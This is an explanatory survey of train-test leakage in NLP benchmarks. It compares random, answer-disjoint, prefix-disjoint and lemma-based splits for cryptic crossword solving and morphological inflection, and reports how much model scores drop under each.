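The researchers then sorted the clues in the random test set by how often their answer had occurred in training. T5's accuracy rose steeply and roughly logarithmically with this count. Each doubling added about the same number of points, so going from one training clue to two helped about as much as going from ten to twenty.

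Common words are easier to solve, but that explains little of this rise, because the answer-disjoint test set has just as many common answers and T5 solved less than 8% of it. Efrat and colleagues attribute much of the difference to clues that paraphrase each other. Other pairs in the random split are similar without being paraphrases. For example, "animal in forest, a grizzly" and "animal in forest, a gazelle" both hide STAG in the same letters, "forest, a g".

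If T5 solved about 8% of the random test clues with unseen answers, the calculation used earlier for the Guardian set implies that it solved 56% to 66% of the clues with answers seen in training. The Guardian range was only 20% to 25%, but Rozner and colleagues used a smaller version of T5 for that set, and its average answer had fewer than half as many training clues.

Rozner and colleagues repeated the Cryptonite experiment with the same model but different training settings, including a learning rate about a thirtieth as high. They got 53.2% on the random split and 10.9% on the answer-disjoint split, a drop of 42 points instead of 48.5. Most of the drop remained, but its exact size evidently depends on the training settings as well as on how the data is split.

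### Scoring a subset or training again

Each comparison above needed a second round of training. A cheaper method keeps the model trained on the random split and scores it only on the test clues whose answers happen not to occur in training, much as Lewis and colleagues did with their no-overlap questions. Rozner and colleagues tried both methods on the Guardian set with T5-base, the smaller model:

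| T5-base on the Guardian set | Top answer correct | Correct answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, all test clues | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Random split, unseen answers only | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Retrained on answer-disjoint split | 3.2% | 12.9% |

Either method would have revealed the problem. The results for the top answer differ by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. The 3.2-point gap in the last column is too large to be chance, given the thousands of clues in each group.

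The gap arises partly because the two methods test different clues. On the random split, a test clue has a 16% chance of counting as unseen if its answer has three clues in all, and a 1% chance if its answer has six. Scoring only the unseen clues therefore tests the model almost entirely on answers that setters rarely use, many of them presumably obscure words or phrases. An answer-disjoint test set contains common and rare answers in their usual proportions, so it should be easier.

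The models have also learned from different material. An answer with three clues has a 94% chance of appearing in the random training set, but only a 60% chance of appearing in the answer-disjoint one. The random set therefore contains more answers, while the answer-disjoint set contains more clues for each answer it includes. It is hard to predict which helps a model more with a new answer.

The choice of split also affects which version of the model scores best on the development set. In a random split, most development clues have answers that appeared in training, so a version that recalls those answers well scores higher. Recall does not help in an answer-disjoint split, where the version that handles new answers best scores highest. Shwartz and colleagues noticed the same effect in their word pairs.

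Together these differences can raise or lower a model's score. The original papers on the enzyme models scored them on test pairs whose molecule did not occur in training, and Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues retrained the same models on splits with no shared molecules. On a correlation measure where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means guessing, one model, ProSmith, rose from 0.29 to 0.35, while another, ESP, fell from 0.27 to 0.10. The retrained models had new training, development and test sets, and the original ESP had also used a different training procedure, so the changes cannot be attributed to a single cause.

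Retraining took Rozner and colleagues about 100 minutes on one graphics card, but it may not be feasible for a much larger model. The method that needs no retraining is then still useful, because it shows how that particular model handles answers it has not seen. Retraining shows what the same training method learns when memorised answers do not help during development.

### Grading test items by similarity

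An answer either occurs in training or it does not, but many tasks have no key as clear as this. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, replaced the yes/no rule with a scale. For each test item, their program compares its wording with that of every training item and records the highest similarity it finds. It counts the words in each text, ignores very common words such as "the", and takes the cosine of the angle between the two sets of counts. When no word occurs twice in a text, this comes to:

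similarity = shared words / √(words in first text × words in second text)

The two ROSETTE clues are "what we learn by accepting established award" and the same clue with "fixed" in place of "established". After removing "what", "we" and "by", each has four words. They share three, so their similarity is 3/4 = 0.75. The BERT clues "Confused, Bret makes a language model" and "Model Sesame Street character" have five and four words and share one, so their similarity is 1/√20 = 0.22. Elangovan and colleagues divided the scale at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The ROSETTE pair would fall in the top band and the BERT pair in the bottom one, although the clues in each pair share an answer.

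They fine-tuned the language model BERT on several datasets and scored it separately on each band. They also ranked the test items by similarity and divided the ranking into quarters, because the bands differed greatly in size. For the first two datasets in the table, the model has to find names in scientific text and patents, and the scores are F1 percentages. For the third, it classifies film reviews as favourable or not, and the scores are accuracy.

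| Similarity to training set | Gene names | Chemical names | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 75.4 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Second quarter | 79.8 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Third quarter | 82.1 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Highest quarter | 85.9 | 97.3 | 92.9 |

Scores rise steadily in the first two columns but hardly change in the third. Word counts are a poor guide to opinions. For example, "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" have a similarity of 1 once common words are removed. On a fourth dataset, in which the model picks out texts about protein interactions, accuracy fell from 88.8% in the quarter with the lowest similarity to 77.3% in the quarter with the highest. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the mix of texts caused this. Half of the training texts were about such interactions, but only 17% of the test texts were, and that 17% was slightly more similar to the training set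 than the rest.

Oddly, the model did worse on gene-name sentences in the top band than on those in the band below, with an F1 of 78.5 against 87.1. The top band held only 47 of the 5,000 sentences, and six of these, which also occurred word for word in the training set, caused most of the gap. The model had evidently failed to learn those six, so even an exact copy in the training data does not guarantee a correct answer.

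The average similarity over the whole test set can serve as a warning before anyone trains a model. On AIMed, a dataset of sentences about proteins, it was 0.97 for a random split. When all sentences from the same document stayed on the same side of the split, it fell to 0.67, and the F1 of the language model BioBERT fell from 77.9 to 64.4. The F1 of two other models fell by 13 and 14 points.

In *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025) object that this average counts only the nearest training item. A test clue with one very similar clue in training gets the same value as a test clue with twenty, yet the Cryptonite results show that the number matters a lot. Their measure adds up the similarities between all pairs of items in different sets, and their program searches for a split that makes the total small. This is easy when similarity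 means having the same answer, because any answer-disjoint split brings the total to zero. With graded similarities the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The program therefore groups similar items into a few dozen clusters and divides the clusters between the sets as well as it can.

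## Shared word stems and the first-two-letters split

The clue "Melon crushed for another fruit (5)" is an anagram that gives LEMON. A setter could also write "Melons crushed for other fruit (6)" for LEMONS. An answer-disjoint split treats LEMON and LEMONS as different answers, so it may put the first clue in the training set and the second in the test set. A model that has memorised the first clue then only has to add an S to answer the second. The same problem arises with ABDICATE and ABDICATES.

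The nearest-neighbour program cannot use this because it copies whole answers. T5 writes its answers piece by piece, so it can attach an ending to a word it learned in training. The letter count indicates that an ending is needed, though T5-base matches the count only loosely. With the count in the clue, 48.5% of its top ten candidates had the right length, compared with 16.2% without it.

The marking scheme can correct for a model's errors in answer length. Rozner and colleagues had T5-base produce 100 candidates for each clue, discarded those of the wrong length, and marked the top remaining one. If the model ranks LEMON first and LEMONS second for a six-letter answer, the filter removes LEMON and LEMONS is marked instead.

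They therefore argued that Efrat and colleagues' answer-disjoint split of Cryptonite was not strict enough. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024) repeats the criticism.

### Grouping by the first two letters

English inflection mostly changes the end of a word, so the forms of a word usually start with the same letters. Rozner and colleagues therefore put all answers with the same first two letters in the same set. They call this prefix-disjoint split "word-initial disjoint".

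Their code assigns the groups with MD5, a hash function. MD5 turns any text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Python's built-in hash function would not work, because it can give different numbers each time a program starts. To get sets of roughly 60%, 20% and 20%, one can divide the number by five and look at the remainder:

```
function key(answer):
    letters = answer in lower case, without spaces or punctuation
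    return the first two characters of letters

function choose_set(answer):
    r = remainder of MD5(key(answer)) divided by 5
    if r is 0, 1 or 2:  return train
    if r is 3:          return dev
    if r is 4:          return test
```

The function that assigns answers by their first two letters requires no record of earlier assignments. If someone later adds a clue for ABBEY, the function will put it in the same set as the other AB answers. It also puts AB answers in the same set in any other collection of clues.

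Here is the rule applied to eleven words, with invented remainders:

| Answers | Group | Remainder | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABACUS, ABDICATE, ABDICATES | AB | 1 | training |
| LEMON, LEMONS | LE | 4 | test |
| HAPPY | HA | 4 | test |
| UNHAPPY | UN | 0 | training |
| MOUSE | MO | 4 | test |
| MICE | MI | 1 | training |
| GO | GO | 3 | development |
| WENT | WE | 2 | training |

The prefix-disjoint split keeps LEMON and LEMONS in the same set, and does the same for ABDICATE and ABDICATES. Rozner and colleagues published files for all three of their splits. In the prefix-disjoint files, the training set contains a clue for ABED, so it must also contain every other answer starting with AB.

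### Unrelated words together, related words apart

The first-two-letters rule puts unrelated words such as ABACUS and ABDICATE in the same group. As with NOWHERE and NOW HERE, this leaks nothing, but it makes the groups much larger than necessary. It also means that a model tested on AB answers has not been trained to write any answer that begins with AB.

The rule also misses related words whose first two letters differ, although Rozner and colleagues write that it ensures that inflections and spelling variants of a word stay together. It separates inflections such as MOUSE/MICE, FOOT/FEET, MAN/MEN, RUN/RAN and GO/WENT. It also separates the spelling variants TYRE/TIRE and ENQUIRE/INQUIRE.

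Some of these pairs leak more than others. A clue for MICE may well use "rodents" where a clue for MOUSE uses "rodent", and any model trained on a lot of English will have learned the plural. HAPPY and UNHAPPY are closely related, but their clues might define them as "content" and "sad", so memorising the first would help less with the second. The rule also uses only the first two letters of a phrase, so it can put CREAM in the training set and ICE CREAM in the test set.

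Grouping words by their first letter would keep MOUSE with MICE, but it would leave only 26 groups to divide among three sets. Grouping by the first three letters would produce smaller groups and separate ABACUS from ABDICATE, but it would also split pairs such as WRITE and WROTE, which two letters keep together.

### Few groups of very different sizes

There are 676 possible two-letter pairs, and many, such as QX, begin no English word. Far more answers begin with RE or CO than with YT. A hash function assigns pairs to sets without regard to how many answers each pair contains, so the sets can end up far from their target sizes. The Guardian's answer-disjoint split has 59.8% of the clues in training, but the prefix-disjoint split has only 53.3%, with 22.9% in development and 23.8% in test. The prefix-disjoint training set is therefore 11% smaller than the answer-disjoint one.

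A short calculation gives a sense of how uneven the groups are. If N groups of equal size each had a 60% chance of joining the training set, then:

standard deviation of the training share = √(0.6 × 0.4 / N)

This is 1.9 percentage points for 676 groups, which would make a 6.7-point shortfall very unlikely. For 100 groups it is 4.9 points, and the same shortfall would not be unusual. A small number of large groups probably hold most of the clues.

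Large groups also make a score less certain than the number of test clues suggests. Clues in one group often share a piece of wordplay. Setters use "about" for RE and "the French" for LE, for example, so a model that misses this in one clue may miss it in many. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of clues per group, and ρ measures how much more alike the results are within a group than between groups. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if every clue in a group has the same result. Suppose there are 2,000 test clues in 20 groups of 100, with ρ = 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so the 2,000 clues give about as much precision as 670 independent ones. For a model that scores 10%, the standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.2 points. When groups differ in size, the effect is larger because most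 clues are in the big groups.

### Grouping by lemma or by edit distance

One could also group answers by lemma. Another option is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. The three methods disagree about many pairs:

| Pair | Same first two letters | Same lemma | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABDICATE, ABDICATES | yes | yes | 1 |
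| ABDICATE, ABDICATION | yes | no | 3 |
| ABDICATE, ABACUS | yes | no | 5 |
| MOUSE, MICE | no | yes | 3 |
| GO, WENT | no | yes | 4 |
| HAPPY, UNHAPPY | no | no | 2 |
| TYRE, TIRE | no | no | 1 |
| COLD, GOLD | no | no | 1 |

Grouping by lemma is the most direct way to handle inflection. It covers irregular forms and keeps unrelated words apart, so the groups stay small and the sets stay close to their target sizes. But it separates ABDICATE from ABDICATION, which the two-letter rule keeps together. A crossword answer also has no sentence around it, so a program cannot always tell which lemma is right. For example, LEAVES may come from LEAF or LEAVE, and the safe choice is to group it with both.

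Edit distance needs no dictionary, but no threshold works well. A limit of 1 groups COLD with GOLD and still misses MOUSE and MICE. A limit of 4, which would catch GO and WENT, would group every four-letter word with every other. Close pairs can also form chains. COLD, CORD, CARD, WARD and WARM each differ from the next by one letter, so a rule that keeps all close pairs together would put COLD and WARM in the same group, along with many other short words. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer word helps, since one letter matters less in ABDICATES than in GOLD. To avoid chains, one can also choose the test set first and then drop any training clue whose answer is too close to a test answer, much as Gupta and colleagues did with their word pairs.

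Rozner and colleagues attribute only part of the further drop in performance on their prefix-disjoint split to inflection. They did not train T5 on a lemma split, which would have isolated that effect.

### T5 on the three splits

They trained T5-base separately on each split of the Guardian set, and T5-Large on each split of Cryptonite:

| | Random | Answer-disjoint | Prefix-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
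| T5-base, Guardian, top answer correct | 16.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| T5-base, Guardian, correct answer in top ten | 33.9% | 12.9% | 5.8% |
| T5-Large, Cryptonite, top answer correct | 53.2% | 10.9% | 4.9% |

Most of the drop comes from keeping the answers in the training and test sets separate. Splitting by the answers' first two letters lowers T5-base's score by another 2.1 points and T5-Large's by another 6.0, more than half of each model's remaining score. The length filter cannot fully explain the drop, because the researchers did not use it on Cryptonite.

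The right baseline for the 4.9% is the replication's own 10.9%, because both come from the same training settings. That gives a drop of 6.0 points, whereas subtracting 4.9% from Efrat and colleagues' original 7.6% would give only 2.7.

The small number of groups does not seem to have distorted the Guardian result. T5-base also scored 1.1% on the development set, which contains entirely different groups. The test clues were also no harder than usual. Deits's rule-based solver scored 7.3% on both the random and the prefix-disjoint test sets. A simpler program, which looks up a clue's first and last words in the dictionary database WordNet and suggests related words, scored 2.6% on both.

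Could related words account for the whole of the second drop? Suppose a related answer in training helps as much as the identical answer would, and that clues without one are as hard as those in the prefix-disjoint test set. The share of test clues that would need a related answer is then:

share = (answer-disjoint score − prefix-disjoint score) / (score on familiar answers − prefix-disjoint score)

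T5-base solved an estimated 20% to 25% of the clues with familiar answers, so the share comes to 9% to 11%. The same reasoning gives 10% to 12% for T5-Large on Cryptonite. The true share would have to be higher, because a related word presumably helps less than the identical one. But plurals and verb forms are common enough in crosswords that leakage through them could plausibly explain the entire drop for T5.

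### Mistral and LLaMA

Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar repeated the comparison with larger models in *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B, open models from 2023 with about seven billion weights each, roughly nine times as many as T5-Large. Later systems do better. *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving*, for instance, set a new best score on Cryptonite with a system in which a language model guesses an answer and justifies it in Python code. The older models are still useful here because Sadallah and colleagues fine-tuned them on several splits of the same clues.

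Besides the random and prefix-disjoint splits, they made versions with fewer clues per answer, since they suspected that many different clues for one answer might confuse a model. They also tried two prompts, one of which explained the format of the answer in more detail. Where the prompts gave different scores, the table shows both:

| Split of the Guardian set | Training clues | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
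|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85,428 | 7.4%, 10.3% | 13.0% |
| Random, one clue per answer | 47,844 | 3.8%, 5.0% | 8.0%, 8.1% |
| Prefix-disjoint | 75,847 | 0.5%, 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Prefix-disjoint, half the clues per answer | 69,339 | 0.4%, 0.8% | 1.7%, 1.8% |
| Prefix-disjoint, one clue per answer | 42,793 | 0.6%, 0.9% | 1.7%, 1.5% |

The set sizes indicate that the second row is in effect an answer-disjoint split. Both versions with one clue per answer contain 56,288 clues in total. In the prefix-disjoint version, no answer can occur on both sides, so these clues must have 56,288 different answers. The random version has the same total, so no answer can repeat there either. The total is slightly higher than the 55,783 answers that Rozner and colleagues counted, perhaps because answers that differ only in spacing, such as NOWHERE and NOW HERE, were counted separately.

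On this reading, Mistral lost about 5 points when its test answers were new and almost 7 more when their first two letters were new as well. T5-base lost 13.1 of its 15.2 points at the first step. LLaMA2-7B falls in between, with slightly more than half of its loss at the first step. Mistral's 8% may be too low for a fair comparison, because it had far fewer training clues than on the ordinary random split and because keeping one clue per answer gives rare answers more weight in the test set.

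Related words are a less convincing explanation for Mistral than for T5. By the same calculation, Mistral solved about 14% to 16% of the clues with familiar answers in the random test set. Leakage through related words could account for the fall in its score from 8.0% to about 1.6% only if between 44% and 50% of the test answers had a relative in training that helped as much as the identical answer.

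The marking did make related words unusually helpful. Most of the models' outputs had the wrong length, so the researchers cut each one to the required number of letters before marking it. If Mistral had learned LEMONS, or even LEMONADE, in training and wrote it for a clue whose answer was LEMON, the cut made it correct. But cutting helps only when the output is longer than the answer, so it is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

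Another of their results suggests that fine-tuning was partly responsible for the low score on the prefix-disjoint test set. With no fine-tuning and ten solved clues in its prompt, Mistral scored 4.4% on the random test set and 4.6% on the prefix-disjoint one. Fine-tuning on 75,847 clues lowered the second score to 1.2%, perhaps because the model became less likely to write answers with beginnings it had not seen in those clues. The 1.2% therefore understates how well Mistral could solve clues with unfamiliar answers.

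The researchers also tested Mistral on Cryptonite. After fine-tuning on Cryptonite's answer-disjoint training set, the model scored 14.0% and 15.7% with the two prompts, compared with 10.9% for T5-Large in the replication. They then took the version fine-tuned on the Guardian's prefix-disjoint training set and tested it on Cryptonite's test clues, excluding those whose answers were in its training data. It scored 3.1%, compared with 1.2% on the Guardian test set, and they concluded that Cryptonite is somewhat easier. But part of the difference may be due to leakage, because they excluded only identical answers. A Cryptonite clue for ABDICATES could stay in the test even if the model had trained on ABDICATE, whereas the Guardian test set contained no answers starting with AB.

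## Holding out whole words in inflection benchmarks

Rozner and colleagues suspected that related forms such as LEMON and LEMONS leak answers, but they did not train T5 on a split by lemma. Researchers who study inflection have trained models on such splits for dozens of languages. In the inflection task, a model receives a lemma and a set of grammatical features and must produce the matching form, such as "walked" for "walk" and "past tense". Each item is a triple of lemma, features and form, and each lemma has a table of forms.

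SIGMORPHON, a group of researchers in computational morphology and phonology, has run contests on this task since 2016. The 2020 contest covered 90 languages, and the best systems got about 90% of the test forms right on average. Many researchers concluded that the task was more or less solved.

### One inflection table, two splits

Up to then, the contests had mostly divided the triples at random. Here is how a random split might treat the German noun "Kind" (child), next to a split that uses the lemma as the grouping key:

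| Features | Form | Random split | Split by lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative singular | Kind | training | test |
| Genitive singular | Kindes | training | test |
| Dative singular | Kind | development | test |
| Accusative singular | Kind | training | test |
| Nominative plural | Kinder | training | test |
| Genitive plural | Kinder | training | test |
| Dative plural | Kindern | test | test |
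| Accusative plural | Kinder | test | test |

German has several plural endings and no clear rule for choosing among them. A model might well produce "Kinds" or "Kinden" if its training data contains no plural form of "Kind". The random split's training data contains "Kinder" twice, so a model trained on it can copy that form for the accusative plural. For the dative plural, it only has to add -n, which is a very regular step.

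Nearly every test item in a random split gets this kind of help. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for crossword answers. With 70% of all forms in training, the chance that the training set contains another form of a test item's lemma is 70% for an English noun with two forms, 99% for a verb with five, and more than 99.9% for a German noun with eight.

### The 30-point drop

Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2022), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, divided the data of the 2020 contest again, this time by lemma. They put 70% of the inflection tables in training, 10% in development and 20% in test. Then they retrained three of the contest's top-ranked systems and a simpler one of their own, an LSTM (an older type of neural network), and counted a form as correct only if it matched exactly:

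| System | Random split | Split by lemma | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpin | 90% | 76% | 14 |
| CULing | 88% | 63% | 25 |
| Character transformer | 90% | 53% | 37 |
| LSTM | 85% | 39% | 46 |
| Average | 88% | 58% | 30 |

The average drop of 30 points includes the LSTM; the average for the three top-ranked systems alone was about 25. Those three scored within two points of each other on the random split, but DeepSpin led the transformer by 23 points on the split by lemma.

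The drop varied widely between languages. Languages with a lot of data lost about 10 points on average, while some with little data lost as many as 95. The overall figure weights every language equally, so a language with a few hundred training examples counts as much as English. Among language families with at least three languages in the data, the average drop ranged from 23 points for Germanic and Uralic to 42 for Afro-Asiatic. Goldman and colleagues found no sign that some families were inherently easier when data was scarce, and thought the amount of training data explained the differences.

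### Unseen words and unseen feature combinations

An inflection item has two parts that a model may or may not have seen before, the lemma and the combination of features. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, illustrate this with a training set of two items, "see" + present participle → "seeing" and "sit" + past → "sat". Four test items then cover every case:

| Test item | Lemma in training? | Features in training? |
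|---|---|---|
| see + past | yes | yes |
| sit + infinitive | yes | no |
| eat + past | no | yes |
| run + third person singular present | no | no |

Splitting by lemma removes the first two cases and leaves the other two mixed. A random split contains all four, in very uneven numbers. When the researchers sampled 1,600 training items at random, 96% of the test items had a feature combination that also occurred in training. The overall score was therefore a poor measure of performance on the other 4%.

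They then built test sets for Arabic, English, German, Spanish, Swahili and Turkish in which at most half of the items had familiar feature combinations. They used training sets of either 400 items or up to 1,600, and drew each split five times. On average, four systems scored 48 points lower on unseen feature combinations with the small training sets and 50 points lower with the large ones. Unseen lemmas lowered the systems' scores by less than 2 points.

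In some languages, a large loss is unavoidable. A model cannot learn that English uses -ed if the training data contain no past tense forms, and the English gap was 80 points with the larger training set. Turkish should be easier, because each feature usually has its own ending. *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0* (Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the word "guakamole" (guacamole), which has the accusative plural "guakamoleleri" and the dative singular "guakamoleye". Other forms in the table show that -ler- marks the plural and that the dative plural ends in -e, so a student could work out "guakamolelere" even if every dative plural they had seen had a possessive ending. The systems tested in 2023 mostly could not make such inferences. Their Turkish gap was 52 points, compared with 36 for German, whose endings are much less transparent.

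The results also varied a lot between draws. When the researchers controlled the share of unseen feature combinations, the best and worst of the five draws for the same language and system differed by 12 to 13 points on average, compared with about 4 points for ordinary random splits. A drop measured on a single draw can therefore be far from the average.

### One training set for both kinds of word

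By 2023, estimates of the cost of an unseen lemma ranged from nothing to 30 points. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, set out to explain the disagreement. Goldman and colleagues had trained one model on the random split and another on the split by lemma, so the difference between their scores could come from the training data as well as from the test items. Payne and Kodner trained a single model and tested it on both kinds of lemma. For each language, they built the sets like this:

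```
pool = a random half of the lemmas
while the lemmas in the pool have fewer than 9,000 forms in total:
    add another random lemma to the pool

train  = 7,000 random forms from the pool
dev    = 1,000 of the forms left in the pool
test A = 1,000 of the forms then left in the pool
test B = 1,000 random forms of lemmas outside the pool
```

The lemmas in test B cannot occur in training, while those in test A usually do. The 7,000 training forms may miss some lemmas in a large pool, so the researchers scored each item according to whether its lemma had occurred in training. About 99.5% of the test items had a familiar feature combination, which kept that factor out of the comparison.

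They used the 36 languages of the 2020 contest that had at least 10,000 forms, and drew five splits for each. The models were the transformer and DeepSpin from the earlier study, plus CLUZH, a system that builds the form by editing the lemma character by character:

| Model | Lemma seen in training | Lemma not seen | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character transformer | 92.6% | 75.8% | 16.8 |
| CLUZH | 92.1% | 83.2% | 8.9 |
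| DeepSpin | 91.9% | 83.8% | 8.1 |
| Average | 92.2% | 80.9% | 11.3 |

Results again varied widely around the average. In English, all three models scored about 95% on both seen and unseen lemmas. In San Pedro Amuzgos, a language of southern Mexico, they scored between 48 and 71 points lower on unseen lemmas. In Hindi, the transformer fell from 100% on seen lemmas to 44% on unseen ones, while the other two models stayed above 95%. The Hindi forms were evidently predictable from the training data, so the transformer's drop has more to do with how that model learns than with the language.

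### The number of lemmas in training

Every training set had 7,000 forms, but the number of lemmas behind them varied from language to language. Payne and Kodner used this variation to estimate how accuracy depends on L, the number of lemmas in training. They fitted curves of this form, separately for seen and unseen lemmas:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln L))

A positive b means that accuracy rises with the number of lemmas. For the transformer on unseen lemmas, a is −2.56 and b is 0.558. Putting 200 and 2,000 lemmas into the fitted curves gives:

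| Model | 200 lemmas: seen | 200 lemmas: unseen | 2,000 lemmas: seen | 2,000 lemmas: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character transformer | 92% | 60% | 90% | 84% |
| CLUZH | 92% | 79% | 90% | 84% |
| DeepSpin | 92% | 79% | 90% | 85% |

With ten times as many lemmas, the transformer's predicted drop shrinks from 33 points to 6, almost entirely because its accuracy on unseen lemmas rises. Training on dozens of forms of each of 200 verbs gives a model plenty of data on those verbs, but few examples of how verbs differ from one another. Accuracy on seen lemmas falls slightly, perhaps because the same 7,000 forms now include fewer forms of each lemma.

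This evidence comes from comparing languages, and a language with few lemmas in the data may also be harder for other reasons. Varying the number of lemmas within a single language would be a more direct test.

Splitting by lemma reduces the number of lemmas in training even when the amount of training data stays the same. Take 1,000 lemmas with eight forms each. A random 70% of the forms is 5,600 forms, which will almost certainly include at least one form of every lemma. Putting 70% of the lemmas in training also gives 5,600 forms, but from only 700 lemmas. Goldman and colleagues reported that their new training sets had 3.5% fewer examples on average, but Payne and Kodner found that they had 28.8% fewer lemmas. The models trained on the split by lemma therefore had no training examples from the test lemmas, and also had less of the variety that helps with new lemmas.

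### Where the other 19 points went

Payne and Kodner say the 30-point figure was too high because of this loss of lemmas. By their own estimate, however, the loss had a small effect. They repeated the earlier experiment on 34 languages from three families and used the results to predict the drop with a constant number of lemmas. The predicted drop was 13.1 points with the number held constant and 15.7 with it reduced, an average difference of 2.5 points. For the transformer, the difference was 4.9 points.

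Most of the gap between 30 and 11 points must therefore have other causes. The transformer and DeepSpin, which both studies tested, lost an average of 25.5 points in the first study and 12.5 in the second, a difference of 13 points. The smaller number of lemmas accounts for about 3 of these, and most of the other 10 probably come from the choice of languages. Payne and Kodner excluded the smallest datasets by requiring 10,000 forms, and their median language had 1,015 lemmas in training, compared with 141 in the earlier study. The remaining 6 points of the overall gap arise because the second study left out CULing and the weak LSTM and added CLUZH.

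Their repetition of the earlier experiment shows what can happen with very little data. In Sotho, a language of southern Africa, the transformer scored 98% on the random split and 0% on the split by lemma, where CLUZH and DeepSpin got every test form right. An average that includes such cases is a good reason to be cautious about training a transformer on a few hundred forms, but a poor guide to results with several thousand.

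The reason the 2023 study found almost no drop is less clear. Payne and Kodner suggest that familiarity with a lemma may help only when the feature combination is familiar too, which was true of at most half the items in some of the earlier test sets. The 2023 Arabic results fit this explanation poorly, because a known lemma made little difference even when the features were familiar. With the larger training sets, Kodner and colleagues reported 79.5% for items whose lemma and features had both occurred in training, and 77.3% for items with familiar features but a new lemma.

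The contest has since adopted the split by lemma. In the 2023 edition, no test lemma occurred in training in any of the 26 languages (Goldman, Batsuren and colleagues, 2023, *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2023 Shared Task 0*). The best system averaged 84.3%, ranging from 55.6% in Navajo to 99.4% in Khaling, a language of Nepal. Each training set had 10,000 forms, so languages with small inflection tables needed more tables. Most languages needed 500, while Danish needed 2,000 and English 3,000. In these two languages, a simple program that learns rules for adding and removing endings matched or beat every neural system. The organisers suggest that the larger number of lemmas may have helped the program.

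Splitting by lemma caused a different problem in Japanese. Written characters often occur in only one lemma, so the test set was full of characters that the model had never seen. The organisers' transformer scored 26.3%. The competing neural systems replaced unknown characters with placeholders, then copied the originals back from the lemma, and scored 93% to 95%. Almost all of the transformer's shortfall therefore came from failing to copy characters and had little to do with Japanese inflection.

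### Rare and invented words

The systems in these contests learn inflection from the training set alone, so removing a lemma from that set makes it new to them. Large language models have already been trained on a great deal of other text, so researchers often test them on rare or invented words instead.

*MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses the first option for Modern Greek. The benchmark has 500 items, each with a different lemma, and favours words that are uncommon in film subtitles. A model has to write either one form or a whole set, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense, and an item counts as correct only if every form is right. The researchers' own company made the best-scoring model, which reached 84.0%, by further training the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 63.0%. The company kept all 500 lemmas out of the additional training data on inflection,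 so the 21-point gain cannot come from memorising their forms in that data.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret because, as Perros and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have seen the lemmas and their forms. Only 224 of the 500 lemmas are rare by the benchmark's threshold, and a word at that threshold occurs about once in every million words, so a billion words of Greek would contain it about a thousand times. The researchers also did not test a matching set of common words, which would have shown how much the models gain from familiarity.

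*Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) makes that kind of comparison for Arabic, using real and invented words. Arabic builds many words by fitting the consonants of a root into a pattern of vowels, so a model that knows the pattern should be able to apply it to an invented root. GPT-4o did well on both kinds of word, while the accuracy of most other models fell sharply on the invented ones. The drop comes from changing the words rather than the training data, but invented roots may also be harder to process for reasons unrelated to memory.

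Success on unseen real words does not necessarily carry over to invented ones either. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained small models on Spanish verbs and tested them on lemmas absent from training. For example, a model had to produce "pongas" from "pongo" and "ponga", all forms of "poner" (to put). The models learned the irregular pattern, but on 15 invented verbs none of them generalised the way 107 Spanish speakers had in an earlier experiment.

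The best-known test with invented words is the wug test, in which a child hears about one "wug" and has to say what two of them are called. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 30 invented nouns per language to test six models and 40 native speakers each of English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The speakers' accuracy ranged from 84.8% in English to 95.7% in Spanish, excluding anyone who got fewer than half the items right. BERT, a much older model that fills in missing words, failed almost completely. The other five, including GPT-4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek, did about as well as people overall and better in English. They were weakest in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four and probably the least training text.

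These new nouns resemble words the models were trained on. Pantelidou and colleagues made them by changing the first consonant of real words, as in "mucumber", "rospital" and "capkin". A model can therefore form the plural of "mucumber" by copying the ending of "cucumbers". Both people and models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", evidently by analogy with "fungi". The researchers marked this wrong because the regular plural is "sunguses".

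## What the size of the drop shows

Neural networks lose almost nothing on unseen lemmas in English inflection, while T5-Large loses 48 points on Cryptonite's prefix-disjoint split. Researchers usually infer from a large drop that the model had recalled similar items from its training set. But the two splits also differ in several other ways that could cause a drop. Rozner and colleagues, among others, ran control experiments that rule out some of these other explanations.

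### Points, shares and errors

One can state a drop in percentage points, as the share of its score a model kept, or as how many times more errors it made. The three crossword models below went from a random split to a prefix-disjoint one, and DeepSpin, an inflection system, went from a random split to a split by lemma.

| | Random | Disjoint | Drop in points | Share of score kept | Errors multiplied by |
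|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, Guardian | 16.3% | 1.1% | 15.2 | 7% | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Guardian | 13.0% | 1.2% | 11.8 | 9% | 1.1 |
| T5-Large, Cryptonite | 53.2% | 4.9% | 48.3 | 9% | 2.0 |
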